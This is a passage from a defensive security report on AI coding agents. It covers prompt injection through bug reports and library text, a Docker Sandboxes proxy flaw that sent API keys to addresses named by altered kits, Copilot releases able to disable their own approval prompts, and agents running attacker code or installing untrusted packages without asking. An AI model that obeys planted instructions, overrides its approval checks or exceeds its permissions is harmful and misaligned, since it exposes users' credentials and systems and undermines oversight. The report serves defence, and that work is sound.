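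The same restriction can control what comes in. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, describes researchers who traced installations of untrusted code to agents including Claude and Codex. One of the researchers, Alon Hertz, said that agents treat vendors' documentation as ground truth and that their human supervisors don't question it either. A company registry that holds only reviewed packages would probably have stopped many of those installations, but developers would have had to wait for the reviews.

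Build jobs need a stricter rule because nobody is watching when they run. A job that reads text from outsiders should hold no secrets. Suppose the payments company wants an agent to sort incoming bug reports. One job can read the report with no credentials and output one of five labels. A second job, which holds the token, accepts only those labels and applies the one it receives. At worst, a sentence planted in a report can then cause a wrong label. The company gives up the main appeal of such agents, their ability to read a bug report and submit the repair on their own. It can recover part of this if the first job writes a proposed change to a file and a person reads the file before the second job uploads it.

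The last limit is human review before release, and its value depends on where the company puts it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, with one approval prompt in each session showing a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode's second model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Of the 116 that auto mode let through, the testers had refused six. Adding human approval after the second model would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

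These testers had no code at stake, and Anthropic had a product decision to defend, so 13.6% probably understates how often an engineer guarding a live system would refuse a dangerous command. The decline within sessions is more worrying. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's individual requests and 39% of the plans it presents. Plans may deserve rejection more often, but the difference suggests that people do think when the question is large and comes rarely. A company with limited attention should focus it on the plan and on the finished change, including new packages and altered build scripts. This causes delays, and somebody still has to review the code, which an agent can write faster than people can read.

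### A sandbox that sent keys to the wrong place

Docker Sandboxes applies several of these limits at once and adds a way to keep API keys from the agent. The developer stores the key on the host, and the agent sends its requests with a placeholder. A *proxy*, a program that passes traffic on, replaces the placeholder with the real key as each request leaves. Hostile code inside the virtual machine can still use the service, but it never receives the key.

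The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) explains how this failed. The agent's configuration comes in a package called a *kit*, which an outside author may have written. The kit lists the addresses that should receive the key. From version 0.43.0, released on 15 September, Docker asked the developer to approve those addresses and recorded the answer. But the proxy never used the recorded addresses. It checked only that the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic, and then sent the key to whatever addresses the kit's current version listed.

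A later version of an approved kit could therefore name a new address and receive the key there without a new prompt. Peyton Kennedy, who described the flaw in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, confirmed this with a dummy key and a test server. Deleting the sandbox did not remove the approval. The key left through the proxy that Docker had built to protect it, even though the agent stayed inside its virtual machine. The five-country guidance had warned in May about a similar error, in which a system checks a permission once and an attacker later exploits the outdated "allow" decision.

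Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November, and nobody had reported an attack by the following day. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, the proxy now has to respect the approved addresses, and Docker treats an approval that names no address as missing, so users with such approvals will have to answer the prompt again. PCQuest lists 13 services that share the faulty code, though Kennedy tested only one of them, and advises users to replace any key that may have leaked.

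Those keys are hard to identify because Docker's log recorded the connection as allowed but not that a key had been sent with it. A company that used outside kits between 15 September and its update can search the log for unfamiliar addresses, but an ordinary-looking entry is weak evidence that no key was sent. Replacing every key that such a kit could use is safer.

The severity scores again depend heavily on what the scorer counts. Kennedy first gave the flaw 9.3 under CVSS 3.1, then lowered it to 8.2 after reclassifying the attack as local. The account behind the stolen key is most of what a customer could lose, but Kennedy and Docker disagree about whether harm to it belongs in the base score. This partly explains why Kennedy scores the flaw 6.9 under CVSS 4.0 and Docker scores it 5.6.

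Earlier flaws in the same product affected its other barriers. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* describes a list of permitted network destinations that did not cover name lookups, which turn a site's name into an address, so data could leave inside the lookup requests. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) describes a block on ICMP (the protocol used by network tests such as ping) that could lapse after a restart. Docker fixed both flaws in version 0.33.0. NHS Digital's *Docker Releases Security Updates for Docker Copy Functionality* reports a third flaw, in which copying files out of a malicious container could let it write elsewhere on the host. Claude Code's built-in sandbox also had an escape flaw, which vuln.today's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) scores at 10.0 and lists as fixed in version 2.1.2.

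These risks are a reason to use overlapping limits. A key stolen through Docker's proxy does far less damage if it expires the same day, opens only one repository and has a spending cap. By default, keys stored in Docker Sandboxes serve every sandbox on the machine. Using a separate key for each project is less convenient but adds a second barrier. Pinning each kit to one reviewed version would also have kept the changed address out, since the attack needed the kit to change after approval.

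### What signatures and build provenance prove

A *digital signature* shows that a file came from whoever holds a particular signing key and that nobody has altered it since. *Build provenance* records the source commit, build service and instructions used to make the file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open framework, grades builds by how hard this record is to forge. At level 1 the maker supplies a record. At level 2 a hosted build service creates and signs it. At level 3 the service also separates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps, so that a compromised build script can't sign a false record.

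Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces long-lived signing keys with short-lived certificates tied to an account, and records each signature in a public log. Docker (2026) added Sigstore signatures for kits this summer, but refusing unsigned kits is optional. Publishers can sign models in a similar way, by signing a list of the hashes of all the model's files. A team that loads the model can then check that it has exactly the files the publisher signed.

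These checks would have stopped some of the attacks in earlier sections. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* notes that the tampered Nx packages of August 2025 went to npm without provenance, so a customer that refused packages without it would have kept them out. The altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace could not have carried a valid signature from Anthropic unless the attacker had also stolen Anthropic's signing key. The checks would not have stopped the attack on the Amazon Q extension, because the attacker's instruction entered a release that Amazon itself published. The signature would have been valid, and accurate provenance would have pointed to Amazon's own build.

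The value of provenance also depends on the identity behind it. Liu and colleagues point out that publishing a skill requires a Markdown file and a week-old GitHub account, but no signature or security review. They cite a Snyk scan of 3,984 skills that found critical security problems in 13.4% of them. Requiring signatures would tie each skill to its author's account, which is useful after an attack, but users would still know very little about an unfamiliar author beforehand.

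None of this describes how a component behaves when it reads hostile text. The versions of Copilot that could turn off their own approval prompts were genuine Microsoft releases. A signed model file may contain a hidden trigger from poisoned training data, and a signed kit from an honest author can run an agent that follows an instruction planted in the text it reads.

### Whether agents should examine untrusted code

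On 8 July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies AI's effects on society, published a demonstration in which Claude Code and Codex ran an attacker's code without asking their users while checking an outside project for security flaws. Its researchers, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov, argue that this can't be fixed in the model, because a model can't separate untrusted data from instructions. They recommend against using any agent that reads untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code, can reach a security-critical environment (including its own host machine), or produces results that inform security decisions. They reject human approval as a safeguard because people under time pressure stop reading prompts.

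This is serious mainly because the agents were doing what their makers recommend them for. A developer who asks an assistant whether a stranger's library is safe has to show it text the stranger wrote. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that the researchers informed both companies and offered help, although the finding fell outside the companies' disclosure policies. Neither company had commented when ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* appeared.

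Anthropic made its case a month later in the article on auto mode. Apollo Research, a British research firm, attacked the second model, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Across all the attacks, the share that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent mode was 5.83%, though OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the result. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

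In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but points to the 11% of dangerous commands it let through and asks for more independent confirmation. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a successful chain of attacks against Claude Code in auto mode. The worst detail, according to Willison (2026), is that auto mode allowed the hostile process to start and then blocked Claude's own attempt to stop it. According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "informative". Its position was that auto mode is a convenience backed by a best-effort check, and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with control of outgoing connections.

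That reply leaves the two sides agreeing on much of AI Now's premise, since neither now relies on the model to protect the machine. AI Now concludes that organisations should keep agents out of sensitive work. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, instead blames giving one process untrusted text, command execution and a sensitive environment, and would separate the three. Mahammadli also warns that a more capable agent can be better at carrying out whatever instruction reaches it.

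The makers can also point to the flaws that AI tools remove. According to Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026), Anthropic said in the spring that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities," including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave early access to companies that maintain such software so that they could repair the flaws first. Maintainers have since patched hundreds of the flaws it reported. Keeping agents away from security work would leave flaws like these for attackers, who have their own models.

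Separating the powers answers most of AI Now's objection, but not the part about security decisions. Suppose the payments company examines an outside library with an agent in a disposable virtual machine that holds no credentials and can contact only the model provider. An attacker who plants text in the library gains little from controlling that machine, but may also control the agent's report. If the agent reports a flaw, engineers can check it themselves, so the finding is useful whatever else the agent read. If it finds nothing, that is almost no evidence that the library is safe, because the library's author may have planted text that persuaded the agent to report no flaws. The company can therefore use agents to look for reasons to reject a library, but should not treat a clean report as the reason to accept one.

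Governments have moved towards a similar position. The five-country guidance of May told organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this would rule out using Larkspur on a payments company's source code. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI for cyber security, starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and expanding the agents' autonomy and privileges later.

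### A checklist, applied to two products

A user organisation can look at how a vendor has handled past flaws and what the product permits, even though it can't inspect the vendor's model or most of its code. The answers below describe Claude Code and Docker Sandboxes in early December 2026.

| Question | Claude Code | Docker Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure channel: can an outsider report a flaw and get an answer? | Yes, through HackerOne; Anthropic closed some disputed reports as "informative" | Docker accepts outside reports and assigns its own CVE IDs |
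| Published advisories: do customers hear about repairs? | For many flaws; the release notes did not mention the Plugin4Shell repair | Yes; the record for CVE-2026-136998 appeared a day after the repair |
| Time to repair | Plugin4Shell: report and repair both in June | CVE-2026-136998 existed for 76 days |
| Retesting: has an outsider checked the repairs? | Apollo retested auto mode after changes | Customers should test the new prompt with a dummy key |
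| Update control: can the customer decide when things change? | Plugins update automatically by default; administrators can fix the permission mode | Built-in agents come from kits marked "latest" |
| Permissions: what can it do by default? | Runs commands with the developer's permissions; a second model reviews them | Separate virtual machine and restricted network, but a live project folder and shared keys |
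| Logs: could the customer reconstruct an attack? | Transcripts on the laptop; a central log needs extra setup | Before 0.55.0, the log showed connections but not key use |

The 76 days run from the release that introduced Docker's flaw to the release that repaired it, so they measure how long customers were exposed, not how quickly Docker responded. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) gives a better sign of Docker's response. It records that the ID was reserved on 11 June and the repaired flaw was published on 18 June, and it credits an outside finder by name. Those seven days are a minimum, because a maker can reserve an ID some time after the report arrives.

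Claude Code does best on repair speed and outside testing. Its weak points are the two that matter most to a customer with a patching team, because a silent repair is hard to prioritise and a closed report leaves the customer to judge the risk alone, as with GhostApproval. The payments company could reasonably use it on its own repositories, inside a virtual machine and with a narrow token. It should set the permission mode centrally, because in August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans where neither the user nor an administrator had set one. Anthropic found that about 5% of command-line users had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules that allowed nearly as much, such as permission to run any Python program. Auto mode suspends such rules, but they apply again when the developer switches to another mode. Larkspur's Python permission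 is similar, so the company should check both tools for rules of this kind.

Docker Sandboxes has the better default limits and a good record of publishing its flaws. It is also changing very quickly, with five stable releases between 3 and 30 November. In the first, Docker announced that built-in agent names now refer to the latest published kit, so the agent inside the sandbox can change even if the sandbox version doesn't. A company that wants control over updates should specify exact kit versions, require them to be signed and give each project its own keys. With those settings, the product is a sensible outer layer for Claude Code or Larkspur, but it would be a poor choice as the only protection for a key that gives access to production.
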